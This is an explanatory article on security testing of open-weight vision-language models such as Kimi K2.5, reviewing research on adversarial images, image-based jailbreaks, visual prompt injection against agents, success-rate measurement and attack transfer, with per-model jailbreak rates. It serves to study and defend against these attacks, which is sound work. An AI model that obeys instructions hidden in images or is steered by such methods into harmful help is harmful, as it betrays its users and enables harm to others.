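# Security review of open vision-language models before release, and who should carry it out

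## How vision-language models are built, published and used

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts and forms, describe photographs to blind users, interpret charts, and operate a computer from screenshots. Some run only on their makers' servers. Many of the most capable are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and anyone can download, run and change them.

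That freedom makes timing important, because a company can repair a flaw in a model on its own servers for every user at once, but it cannot repair copies on other people's machines. As early as 2023, researchers were calling for security tests of vision-language models before they are used. A security review is a planned attempt to make a model fail as an attacker would, after which the findings are recorded and acted on. Who could carry out a review, and who could act on its findings, depends on how developers build these models and who handles them.

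### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one such model, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes each part.

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a parking sign and asks whether parking is free on Sundays. The image encoder cuts the photo into small squares called patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a common size, a photo of 896 by 896 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. The encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the photo. K2.5's encoder has about 400 million parameters. The Kimi Team started from SigLIP-SO-400M, an encoder that Google researchers had published, and trained it further on captions, text inside images and the positions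 of objects.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly. Its own inputs are vectors of a fixed length, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). NVIDIA (2026), which offers K2.5 through its own catalogue, gives that length as 7,168 numbers. The connector, a small neural network, therefore converts the encoder's output into vectors of 7,168 numbers each. If the encoder's vectors are v₁, …, vₙ, the connector is a function f, and the typed question gives the vectors t₁, …, tₘ, then the language model receives one row:

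f(v₁), …, f(vₙ), t₁, …, tₘ

Many connectors also merge neighbouring patches, which shortens the row. The language model processes the whole row and writes its answer one token at a time. K2.5's language model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, because a routing step picks eight of 384 sub-networks, called experts. Every image passes through the encoder, which holds about 0.04 per cent of the total parameters.

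Once the image vectors are in the row, nothing in the architecture separates material to look at from instructions to follow. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* therefore treats images as part of the prompt, as open to manipulation as untrusted text. Its example is Google's PaliGemma 2, which also uses SigLIP as its image encoder. Models from two unrelated companies thus have encoders derived from SigLIP, but they do not necessarily share its weaknesses. The Kimi Team retrained their encoder on about a trillion tokens, and then again together with the language model. Only a test can establish whether a given flaw in SigLIP survived that retraining.

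The design also affects refusals. Late in training, developers train models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, by giving them sample requests with suitable answers and rewarding good responses. If the samples are typed, the model learns to refuse certain patterns of text vectors. A photograph of the same request on paper reaches the model as image vectors, which the refusal training may never have covered. Whether the model still refuses depends on how closely earlier training linked images to words.

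The K2.5 report has evidence that skills carry over between text and images. The Kimi Team used only text examples at the fine-tuning stage and found that the model could then locate and count objects in images. They attribute this to the roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images the model had already trained on. However, the model sometimes ignored the image altogether until the team added reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks that require looking at the picture. That image training also raised the model's scores on three text benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.2 points.

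Skills transfer between text and images in both directions, but incompletely. It is reasonable to infer that refusals do too, and gaps in refusals are more serious. A model that misreads one chart in ten is still useful, but if its refusals fail one time in ten, an attacker can keep trying pictures until one works.

### What "open" covers

A hosted-only model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose "core parameters are made public" (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study how it was made and try to rebuild it. Xie (2026) makes the same distinction in *OpenEmbed* and calls this last group "fully open".

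Companies use "open-source" and "open-weight" loosely. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, called the model "open-source". The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists public weights for the finished model under a modified MIT licence, but none for its base model, and no training code. On the strict definition K2.5 is open-weight, which is the term Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* now uses for its newest flagship. Molmo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2, comes closer to open source. Wiggers's *Molmo 3* (2026) announced it on 3 December 2026 with open weights, data and code, although 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) noted that the training code was still to come.

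A tester who has a model's weights can run any number of attacks in private and observe the model's internal computations during them. Access to the training data also lets the tester investigate where a flaw came from. If the model is available only as a hosted service, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, and the service's owner can monitor the test and stop it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Public weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which spreads it well beyond Moonshot's infrastructure (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

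A developer can offer a model through an API before releasing its weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its API on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It met that date. For those twelve days, the model was in practice hosted-only, and Moonshot could still have changed it for everyone.

### The chain from encoder to user

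Several parties stand between the first public encoder and the person who uploads a photo, and each has partial control. The table lists their powers, using K2.5 as the example.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder publisher (Google, for SigLIP) | Its own encoder and training data | Later versions of its encoder | Its own download page |
| Developer (Moonshot AI) | The whole training process; traffic on its own service | Its hosted model at any time; new weights, for those who fetch them | Its service and its official files |
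| Modifier (anyone who retrains, compresses or combines the weights) | The weights and its own added data | Anything in its own version, refusals included | Its own version |
| Model repository (Hugging Face) | Uploaded files and download counts | Its upload rules and page warnings | Files on its site |
| Hosting company (NVIDIA and others) | Traffic on its servers | Numerical precision, settings, filters | Its own service |
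| Deployer (a firm that builds the model into a product) | Its users' inputs and the model's answers | Instructions, filters, what an answer can trigger | Its product |
| User | Their own inputs and answers | Their own inputs | Their own use |
| Evaluator | The weights after a download; otherwise only answers | Nothing in anyone else's copy | Nothing, but can publish findings |

No entry in the last column reaches a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

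According to NVIDIA's listing, K2.5 appeared on Hugging Face and in NVIDIA's catalogue on the same day, 26 January 2026. Moonshot also offered the model through its own app and API, and recommended that API for reproducing its official scores. For customers using outside hosts, it provided a link to a tool for identifying the accurate ones. The same weights can evidently behave differently on different hosts, so a review of Moonshot's service does not automatically cover the others.

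On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K2.5, users also asked for modifications. They asked for other numerical formats, for a far smaller version, and for someone to "abliterate" the model, which is slang for stripping out its refusals. A model without its refusals would still carry the K2.5 name, but Moonshot's own safety tests would no longer apply to it. Without being asked, outsiders have also posted scores on the page for coding, mathematics and document reading. Independent researchers have tested the model's safety too.

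Further down the chain, an insurer might rent K2.5 from a hosting company to assess photos of damaged cars. The insurer writes the model's standing instructions and decides whether an answer can trigger a payment, but it may know nothing about SigLIP or how Moonshot trained the refusals. A customer sends in a photo, which may come from a garage or a stranger on the internet. That third party controls part of the model's input despite having no place in the chain.

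A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not the copies people have downloaded. In August 2026 Moonshot announced that it would retire K2.5 at the end of the month, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面Kimi K2.5本月底退役，2.8万亿参数K3已全面接棒* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) reported that the phone and electronics maker Xiaomi shut down its hosted MiMo-V2.5 models on 21 October and moved API customers to the V2.6 family. For customers of a hosted service, such a shutdown removes the old version along with its flaws. Someone with the K2.5 files on a private server can keep using them for years, and Moonshot has no list of such people to warn.

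### Open models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight vision-language model at the start of December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone may download it, but few can run it because the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026), far more than any home graphics card can hold. Most people will use it through a hosting company, which gives hosts more influence over safety than people might expect with an open model.

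Molmo 3 is among the smaller models, with versions of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger version needs a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a hobbyist can buy. Developers widely use Alibaba's Qwen models as a base for other models. Xie's OpenEmbed, for instance, retrains Qwen3.5 into a family of search models. These produce vectors for matching images with text and do not answer questions, so they are not vision-language models in the sense used here. NVIDIA describes the older and smaller PaliGemma 2 as widely used. No exact usage figures exist, because people can run downloaded copies without reporting it to anyone.

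How far these models trail closed, hosted-only ones depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index of ability. For K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days on 3 December. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, it was 177 days. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and four to six months on public ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards questions they have seen.

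All of these measure general ability, and the gap is smaller on images alone. In January, by the Kimi Team's own figures, K2.5 scored 78.5 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, against 81.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 79.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By December, Molmo 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that fits on one graphics card, was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 13 visual abilities that Ai2 measured, according to 智东西. Astra is one of the strongest closed models available, but Ai2 chose the measures, and they include abilities it built Molmo 3 for, such as judging distance and finding the same point from different angles.

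## How images are used to attack these models, and how vulnerability is measured

Calling a vision-language model insecure can mean several things. If an insurer uses a model to assess photos of damaged cars, a fraudster could alter a photo so that the model reports a dent that is not there. An employee could use a picture to get the model to help with something it would normally refuse, such as forging a document. A garage could print an instruction in the corner of its invoice telling the model to approve the claim. A criminal could use a copy of the same model to look for holes in the insurer's network. These problems have different victims and remedies, and a model can do well on a test for one and badly on a test for another.

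### Four meanings of security

| Problem | Who attacks | What goes wrong | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | An outsider who supplies or alters an image | The model describes the image wrongly | Whoever relies on the answer |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse | Usually other people |
| Visual prompt injection | A third party whose image the model processes | The model follows instructions in the image against its user's wishes | The user |
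| Hacking ability | The user | Nothing: the model works as built | The owners of the systems under attack |

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often in ways people can't see, to make a model misread it or misbehave. Attackers can use such images to cause misreading, to jailbreak a model or to inject instructions, so these three categories describe the attacker's goal rather than the technique.

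It isn't always possible to tell from an image whether an error is a reliability problem or the result of an attack. If a model misreads a number plate because the customer's hand shook, that is a reliability problem, but the same photo is an attack if the customer blurred it on purpose to hide the plate. The difference affects how to test. The average error over ordinary photos is a fair guide to how often accidents will happen, but not to how well an attack will work, because an attacker looks for the model's weak points and sends the worst photo they can produce.

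Someone who uses an image to jailbreak their own downloaded copy of an open-weight model has not broken into anything, and they are free to change that copy. They could also have removed its refusals, as some users wanted for Kimi K2.5, so the image adds little to what they could already do. The jailbreak is still a concern if the help it unlocks would hurt somebody else. Image jailbreaks matter more on a hosted service, where users cannot change the weights and are restricted by the host's refusals and filters. The same jailbreak rate can therefore be serious for a hosted service but nearly irrelevant for a private copy of the same weights.

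In the garage invoice example, it is not obvious who counts as the user. If the garage added the small print and the customer photographed the invoice without noticing it, the garage is a third party and the attack is plainly an injection. If the customer added the small print, the person submitting the invoice is also the attacker. But the model is processing claims for the insurer, and the customer is an outsider to that job, so injection is still the better description. Calling it a jailbreak would suggest improving the model's refusals, which will not help because the model should approve valid claims.

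Unlike the rest, hacking ability is not a failure of the model. A jailbreak can only expose ability the model already has. If a small model cannot write working attack code, persuading it to try does little damage, but a test that counts compliance would still record a successful jailbreak.

### Threat models and success rates

A security test starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) adapted this three-part scheme to models that generate text.

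Attackers' access to a model ranges from white-box, where they have its parameters, to black-box, where they see only its inputs and outputs. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access. An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the model must give an answer the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder and usually worth more to a criminal. For example, someone making a fraudulent car insurance claim gains nothing if the insurer's model mistakes the car for a boat and passes the claim to a human.

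Researchers usually limit what the attacker can change with a budget for each pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the condition is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

No colour value in the image may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change people rarely notice. This limit makes sense if a person also looks at the image. If nobody at the insurer opens the photo, the fraudster has no reason to keep the changes small, and a test with a small ε will understate the danger.

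For jailbreaks the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ θ]

The judge, often another language model, gives the answer to attempt i a harmfulness score sᵢ. The term 1[sᵢ ≥ θ] equals 1 if the score reaches a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and the formula averages this term over N attempts. Suppose five answers score 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The success rate is 40 per cent with a threshold of 5 and 60 per cent with a threshold of 4. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter threshold, which counts only full compliance.

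A success rate also needs a baseline, because some models comply with harmful requests without any attack. The number of tries should be reported too. If an image works one time in ten and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real tries are not independent, but a persistent attacker will still do better than the single-try rate. One of the text attacks in OpenRT made 9,705 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 during the test. A hosting company might notice that many calls, but no one else would see them if the attacker ran a private copy of a model.

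### The 2023 call for testing before deployment

Zhao and colleagues, at universities in Singapore and China and the company Sea AI Lab, were early in calling for security tests of these models before use. They wrote that it is "essential to understand their worst-case performance" and named red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as one way to do so. They were concerned that developers were publishing open models, and others were building them into products, before anyone had examined how badly the models could fail.

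The experiments test whether an attacker can make a model misread an image. The attacker has black-box access to the target model and a chosen target answer, may alter the image within a limit of ε = 8, and may not change the typed question. In one example, the model BLIP-2 correctly described a picture of a chair shaped like an avocado. After invisible changes to the picture, it described the picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

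The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker works on a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the target. One surrogate was CLIP, which contains an image encoder and a text encoder that put matching pictures and captions close together. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that does best on

maximise f(x′) · f(h(c)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8

Here c is the target description, h is a public image generator and f is the surrogate's image encoder. The generator draws a picture of the target, such as a sports car. The encoder turns that picture and the altered photo into vectors, and their dot product increases as their directions become more similar. The attacker therefore makes small changes to the pixels of the chair photo so that its vector resembles the sports car's, while a person looking at the photo still sees a chair.

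Zhao and colleagues also tried matching the photo directly to the target text, without generating a picture first. On one version of CLIP, direct matching raised the similarity to the target text to 0.570, against 0.302 for the picture method. But the picture method did better on every target model. They suggest that direct matching overfits, meaning that it exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models lack. An attack's strength on the model it was built on is therefore a poor guide to its strength on other models.

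In the second stage, the attacker sends images to the target model and reads the answers. Let S(x′) be the similarity between the model's answer and the target text, as a text encoder measures it. Someone with the weights could calculate the gradient of S, which gives the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the similarity fastest. A black-box attacker has to estimate it:

gradient ≈ (1/(Nσ)) × Σ [S(x′ + σδₙ) − S(x′)] × δₙ

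Each δₙ is a random pattern of small changes, and σ sets its size. Suppose the current similarity is 0.40, and one random pattern raises it to 0.42 while another lowers it to 0.39. The attacker moves the image towards the first pattern and away from the second, in proportion to how much each changed the similarity. The study used 100 queries for each estimate. This stage doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it only works if the service allows many similar requests.

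The six attacked models were open and had between 224 million and 14.1 billion parameters. The clean photos came from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and each was paired with a target caption chosen at random from another collection. The table gives the similarity between the models' answers and the target captions, averaged across five text encoders.

| Target model | Clean photo | After the surrogate stage | After queries as well |
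|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These are similarity scores, not success rates. Zhao and colleagues write of a "surprisingly high success rate", but the table does not give the share of photos on which a model actually returned the target. An answer about an unrelated photo already scores around 0.4, so that is the effective floor. LLaVA's move from 0.388 to 0.400 is next to nothing, and Img2Prompt barely reacted to the surrogate stage either. BLIP was itself among the surrogates that the study lists, so its high score may reflect an easier case. (The scores for direct matching on BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.)

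The queries made a difference on all six models, and a very large one on Img2Prompt. The study also found that raising the pixel budget for UniDiffuser in steps from 2 to 64 made the photos look steadily worse, while the effect on the answers levelled off. In conversations with MiniGPT-4, the false description carried over into follow-up questions.

The study left much untested. Its attacker wanted a false description, so the results don't show whether images can make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. The researchers ran the models themselves and treated them as if they were hosted, so the attacks didn't face a company's filters or query limits. For models that take a typed question, the researchers used one general question about the image's content, and the answer to a narrower question might be easier or harder to corrupt. They also fed the altered images directly into the models.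 An insurer's app that compresses uploads, or a camera pointed at a printed photo, would disturb the pattern of changes, and Zhao and colleagues left attacks in the physical world to future work. Their evidence supports the claim that open models of the time could fail in ways that ordinary tests would miss, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against a finished product.

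### Altered images against later models

White-box attacks are the natural test for an open model, while black-box attacks give a realistic picture of a hosted one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) gave an attacker full access to LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The attacks were untargeted, meaning they aimed for any wrong answer to a question about a photo. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell on 500 questions from VQA v2, a public test.

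| Pixel budget (out of 255) | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust than LLaVA in the sense that it lost less accuracy, particularly under heavy changes. There is good reason to doubt this, because Llama already got most questions wrong on clean photos and so had fewer right answers to lose. It scored 42.8 per cent on them (41.6 in the run with the largest budget), while Meta reports 75.2 per cent on the full test, a gap Fox and colleagues attribute mostly to their own set-up. At a budget of 8, where changes are hard to see, Llama lost more than LLaVA did, at 9.8 points against 8.4, or 23 per cent of its correct answers against 10 per cent.

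Llama's accuracy also rose as the budget grew from 8 to 128. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every image within a budget of 8 is also within a budget of 128, and an attacker with the larger budget could reuse it. The attack evidently failed to find the most damaging images, so the accuracy figures are best read as upper limits on how well these models would hold up against a better attacker. The study does confirm that small, nearly invisible changes degrade both models, but its ranking of the two should carry little weight.

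Jailbreak studies have reported much larger effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tested eight open and nine commercial models. Five people judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it fulfilled the harmful request. The average success rate was 58.5 per cent across all the models and just over 52 per cent on the commercial ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 20 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 100 per cent on MiniGPT-4. The results depended a good deal on the choice of judge. For an earlier attack in the same comparison, an automatic classifier put the average success rate at 56.3 per cent, while the human judges put it at 22.4 per cent.

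The 58.5 per cent figure comes from an attack with three parts, which target the model through text, the content filters around it and its image encoder, so it does not measure the effect of images alone. GPTFuzzer, an older attack that uses only text, averaged 54.3 per cent on the models where Yang and colleagues could run it. But it scored zero on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, where the three-part attack succeeded between 20 and 42.5 per cent of the time. A company choosing among those three models would learn far more from the individual results than from the averages, which hardly differ.

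Yang and colleagues also tested the image on its own against six open models. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 17.5 per cent without an attack to 59.6 per cent with the image. They had built the image using the encoder from one of the six, MiniGPT-4, so that model's result doesn't show whether the image works on others. Without MiniGPT-4, the average rose from 14.5 to 53.5 per cent. The rate rose from 25 to 85 per cent for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 5 to 47.5 per cent for NVIDIA's NVLM-D, but only from 10 to 17.5 per cent for Llama 3.2 Vision. Each model's rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests 40 requests per model, so the increase for Llama would amount to three more harmful answers.

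Combining more attacks did not always raise the success rate. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the image alone succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time, but the full combination succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. A reviewer who ran only the full combination would have rated that model considerably safer than it was.

### Pictures with a readable meaning

An attacker can jailbreak a model without invisible noise by putting the request, or part of it, into a picture whose content the model can read. OpenRT, a testing toolkit that Wang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026, lets users compare many such attacks. It includes 37 attack methods, most of which use text alone. The published test covers 20 models and reports an average success rate of 49.14 per cent, but only ten of the models faced attacks with images.

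The comparison for those ten models includes nine image attacks, all black-box. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection that covers areas such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment, and GPT-4o-mini acted as judge. The table shows the average success rate over the nine attacks, calculated from the published rates, and the rate for the most successful attack. The last column is for FigStep, which presents the request as a picture of text.

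| Model | Average of nine image attacks | Most successful attack | Picture of text (FigStep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.9% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2% | 75.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 30.8% | 80.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 73.0% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.2% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 90.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.3% | 94.0% | 25.5% |
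| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.9% | 97.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 53.1% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |

The last column indicates whether refusals carry over from typed text to images. They now mostly do for a plain picture of text, at least in the leading closed models, but Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick still complied in 42.5 per cent of cases. A low rate on one well-known attack can also mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 1.5 per cent of the FigStep requests but 75 per cent under another image attack. An attacker can choose whichever method works, so the middle column, which is at least 65 per cent in every row, is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

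Wang and colleagues also argue that images often get past safety training that works for text. Their figures support this for only some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more vulnerable to the nine image attacks (19.2 per cent) than to the 26 others (about 11 per cent), but GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable to the image attacks (14.9 per cent) than to the rest (about 26 per cent). The attacks differ in strength as well as in medium, so neither comparison isolates the effect of using an image. To isolate it, researchers would have to give the same model the same request as typed text and as a picture, and change nothing else.

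### Images that give instructions to an agent

The method that OpenRT lists as "visual prompt injection" is a jailbreak, because the user is the victim of an injection, whereas here the user supplies the picture and wants the harmful answer.

The danger is greatest with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on what they see. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap hotel. The agent takes a screenshot of a booking site, passes it to a vision-language model, and uses the model's output to decide where to click. Anyone who runs the site or advertises on it controls part of that screenshot, and might include readable text addressed to the agent or alter an image in ways the user would never notice. If the attack works, the agent could book the wrong hotel or send the user's details to a stranger.

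*Image Hijacks* (Luke Bailey and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, the team had white-box access to a version of LLaVA and altered images to make the model repeat a message of the attacker's choosing, copy private information into a request to another program, help with harmful tasks, or respond as if a false claim about the world were true. Each of the four attacks worked more than 80 per cent of the time, with pixel budgets from 1 to 64. Copying private information is the closest of the four to an attack on an agent, because a program that carries out the request would pass the information on.

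The same technique produced a misreading, a jailbreak and an injection on one model. A defence that only improves refusals would address the jailbreak but not the other two. An injected instruction to send an email or fill in a form is harmless in itself, so the model has to recognise that it came from someone without the authority to give it. The architecture does not help with this because it does not separate images from instructions.

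To measure attacks on agents, a tester has to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, which a harmfulness judge alone can't establish. The tester should also run the same task without the hidden instruction to rule out ordinary mistakes. Even a low success rate can produce many victims, because one poisoned advert can reach every agent that visits the page, whereas a jailbreaker has to try again for each request. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 50,000 visits would produce 1,000 victims. The deployer can limit the damage, for example by requiring the user's approval for payments.

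White-box results such as Bailey's leave open how well these images transfer, that is, succeed on models other than the one they were built on. This matters because the person who places the advert usually cannot know which model will read it. If the image works only on the model it was built on, most visitors are safe.

### When an attack carries over to another model

Researchers had good reasons to expect that image attacks would transfer easily from one model to another. They had known for years that altered images that fool one image classifier tend to fool others. Text jailbreaks had also transferred from open language models to closed ones such as ChatGPT. Fox and colleagues describe a 2023 study of commercial systems in which altered images caused wrong descriptions in 22 per cent of cases on Google's Bard, 26 per cent on Bing Chat, 45 per cent on GPT-4V and 86 per cent on Baidu's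 ERNIE Bot.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had made themselves. They used white-box access to search for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were.

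The attack images always succeeded on the model they were built against, and safety training did not slow them down. They had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target. An image built against eight models at once broke all eight about as quickly as it would have broken one, but it failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested four nearly identical models. All four started from the same encoder, language model and connector, but three received extra training data. An image built to attack the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60, compared with 87.5 on the first. Further training on the same data weakened the effect. After three passes instead of one, the score was around 40 per cent with the attack and 30 per cent without it.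 The attack did not transfer at all between two models whose connectors were trained differently.

One experiment did produce strong transfer. When the team attacked eight close relatives of a target together, the resulting image worked nearly as well on the target as a direct attack. The exception was again the model with the differently trained connector. Schaeffer and colleagues say they failed to find transferable images "despite serious efforts", but they do not claim that such images are impossible.

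They suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each has roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Among so many images, plenty exploit the quirks of one particular model, or even of eight, and nothing steers the search towards one that exploits something all models share.

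*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, which begins with a simple model of a network. The network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and multiplies that by a fixed vector w to get its output, w · φ(x). A second network can compute the same outputs with a rotated internal vector, as long as it rotates w to match. Changing the input affects both networks identically, because they give the same output for every input. But adding δ to the internal vector changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation that maps the second network's internal vectors to the first's. The same δ can therefore affect the two outputs differently.

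For example, suppose one network stores "comply" in the first of two numbers and "topic" in the second, and another network does the reverse. Raising the first number makes the first network comply, but only changes the topic for the other.

When the internal vector has thousands of numbers, a random rotation nearly destroys the attack. Gupta and colleagues show that the expected size of the effect on the second network, relative to the first, is approximately √(2/(πH)), where H is the vector's length. For a vector of 7,168 numbers, as in K2.5's language model, this is about 1 per cent. Half the time, the push is in the wrong direction. Real networks are not random rotations of one another, so the calculation illustrates the effect but doesn't predict its size for any actual pair of models.

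The argument applies to vision-language models if we treat typed text as the shared input and an image as a direct change to the model's internals. All models that can read English have learned to process a sentence in much the same way, but the connector places image vectors among the text vectors differently in each model. This would explain why attacks stopped transferring between otherwise identical models when their connectors were trained differently.

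Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on several kinds of network. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels transferred between classifiers, but attacks on the internal vectors mostly did not. They also built text-only jailbreaks against pairs of vision-language models from a set of 16 and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher between models that shared a language model. Their image jailbreaks transferred only between models whose connectors produced closely aligned vectors.

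The account is persuasive for jailbreaks, but treating images as changes to a model's internal state has limits. Pixels are also an input, and the misreading attacks did transfer to Bard and GPT-4V. A likely reason is that the two attacks must affect different parts of the model. To cause a misreading, an attacker has to alter a photo of a chair so that the encoder represents it as something like a car. Any encoder trained on captioned pictures must be able to tell chairs from cars, so different encoders learn related distinctions and can make related mistakes. A universal jailbreak has to steer the language model behind the encoder, through a connector that the attacker's surrogate model does not have.

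Images of readable text almost entirely avoid the problem of transferring an attack from one model to another. A photo of a typed sentence means the same to every model that can read, so OpenRT's attacks could work on ten closed and open models without access to their weights. Attackers can also avoid the problem by querying the target and adapting the image to it. This is why Zhao and colleagues' images had little effect on LLaVA when built on a surrogate model, but did affect it once they could send it queries.

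Yang and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Schaeffer and colleagues. The image Yang's team built succeeded on most of the models it was not built on. They argue that developers' reliance on similar encoders has created a monoculture, in which one flaw affects many products. Some of the difference could be because Yang's team attacked the encoder directly, while Schaeffer's team attacked the whole model. Llama 3.2 Vision, which was barely affected, also fits the pattern, since it feeds image information into its language model differently from LLaVA.

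However, Schaeffer's team found no benefit from a shared encoder, and they compared each altered image with its original. Yang and colleagues report a comparison with no attack. Even an ordinary picture can weaken refusals. In another study that Fox and colleagues describe, images related to the request, with no hidden changes, raised the success rate on a small version of LLaVA by more than 30 per cent on average. Until someone repeats the test with an ordinary picture as a control, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from a weakness that the encoders share.

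Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak image built on another SigLIP-based model would probably fail on K2.5, which has a retrained encoder and its own connector, though an image that causes a misreading might still work. A firm that lightly retrains an open model and keeps the result private is in a weaker position, because attackers can download the parent and often several sibling versions, and attacks built on a group of close relatives transferred strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no precise definition of "highly similar", so the firm cannot calculate in advance how much retraining would protect it. It would have to build attacks on the public versions and test them on its private model.

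## What "before deployment" means when anyone can download the model

Once a model is public, it is too late to test it before others have copies, but a firm that retrains it can still test its own version before using it. Calls for testing "before deployment" could therefore refer to any of several moments, and the timing determines what a reviewer's findings can still change.

### Release happens once, deployment many times

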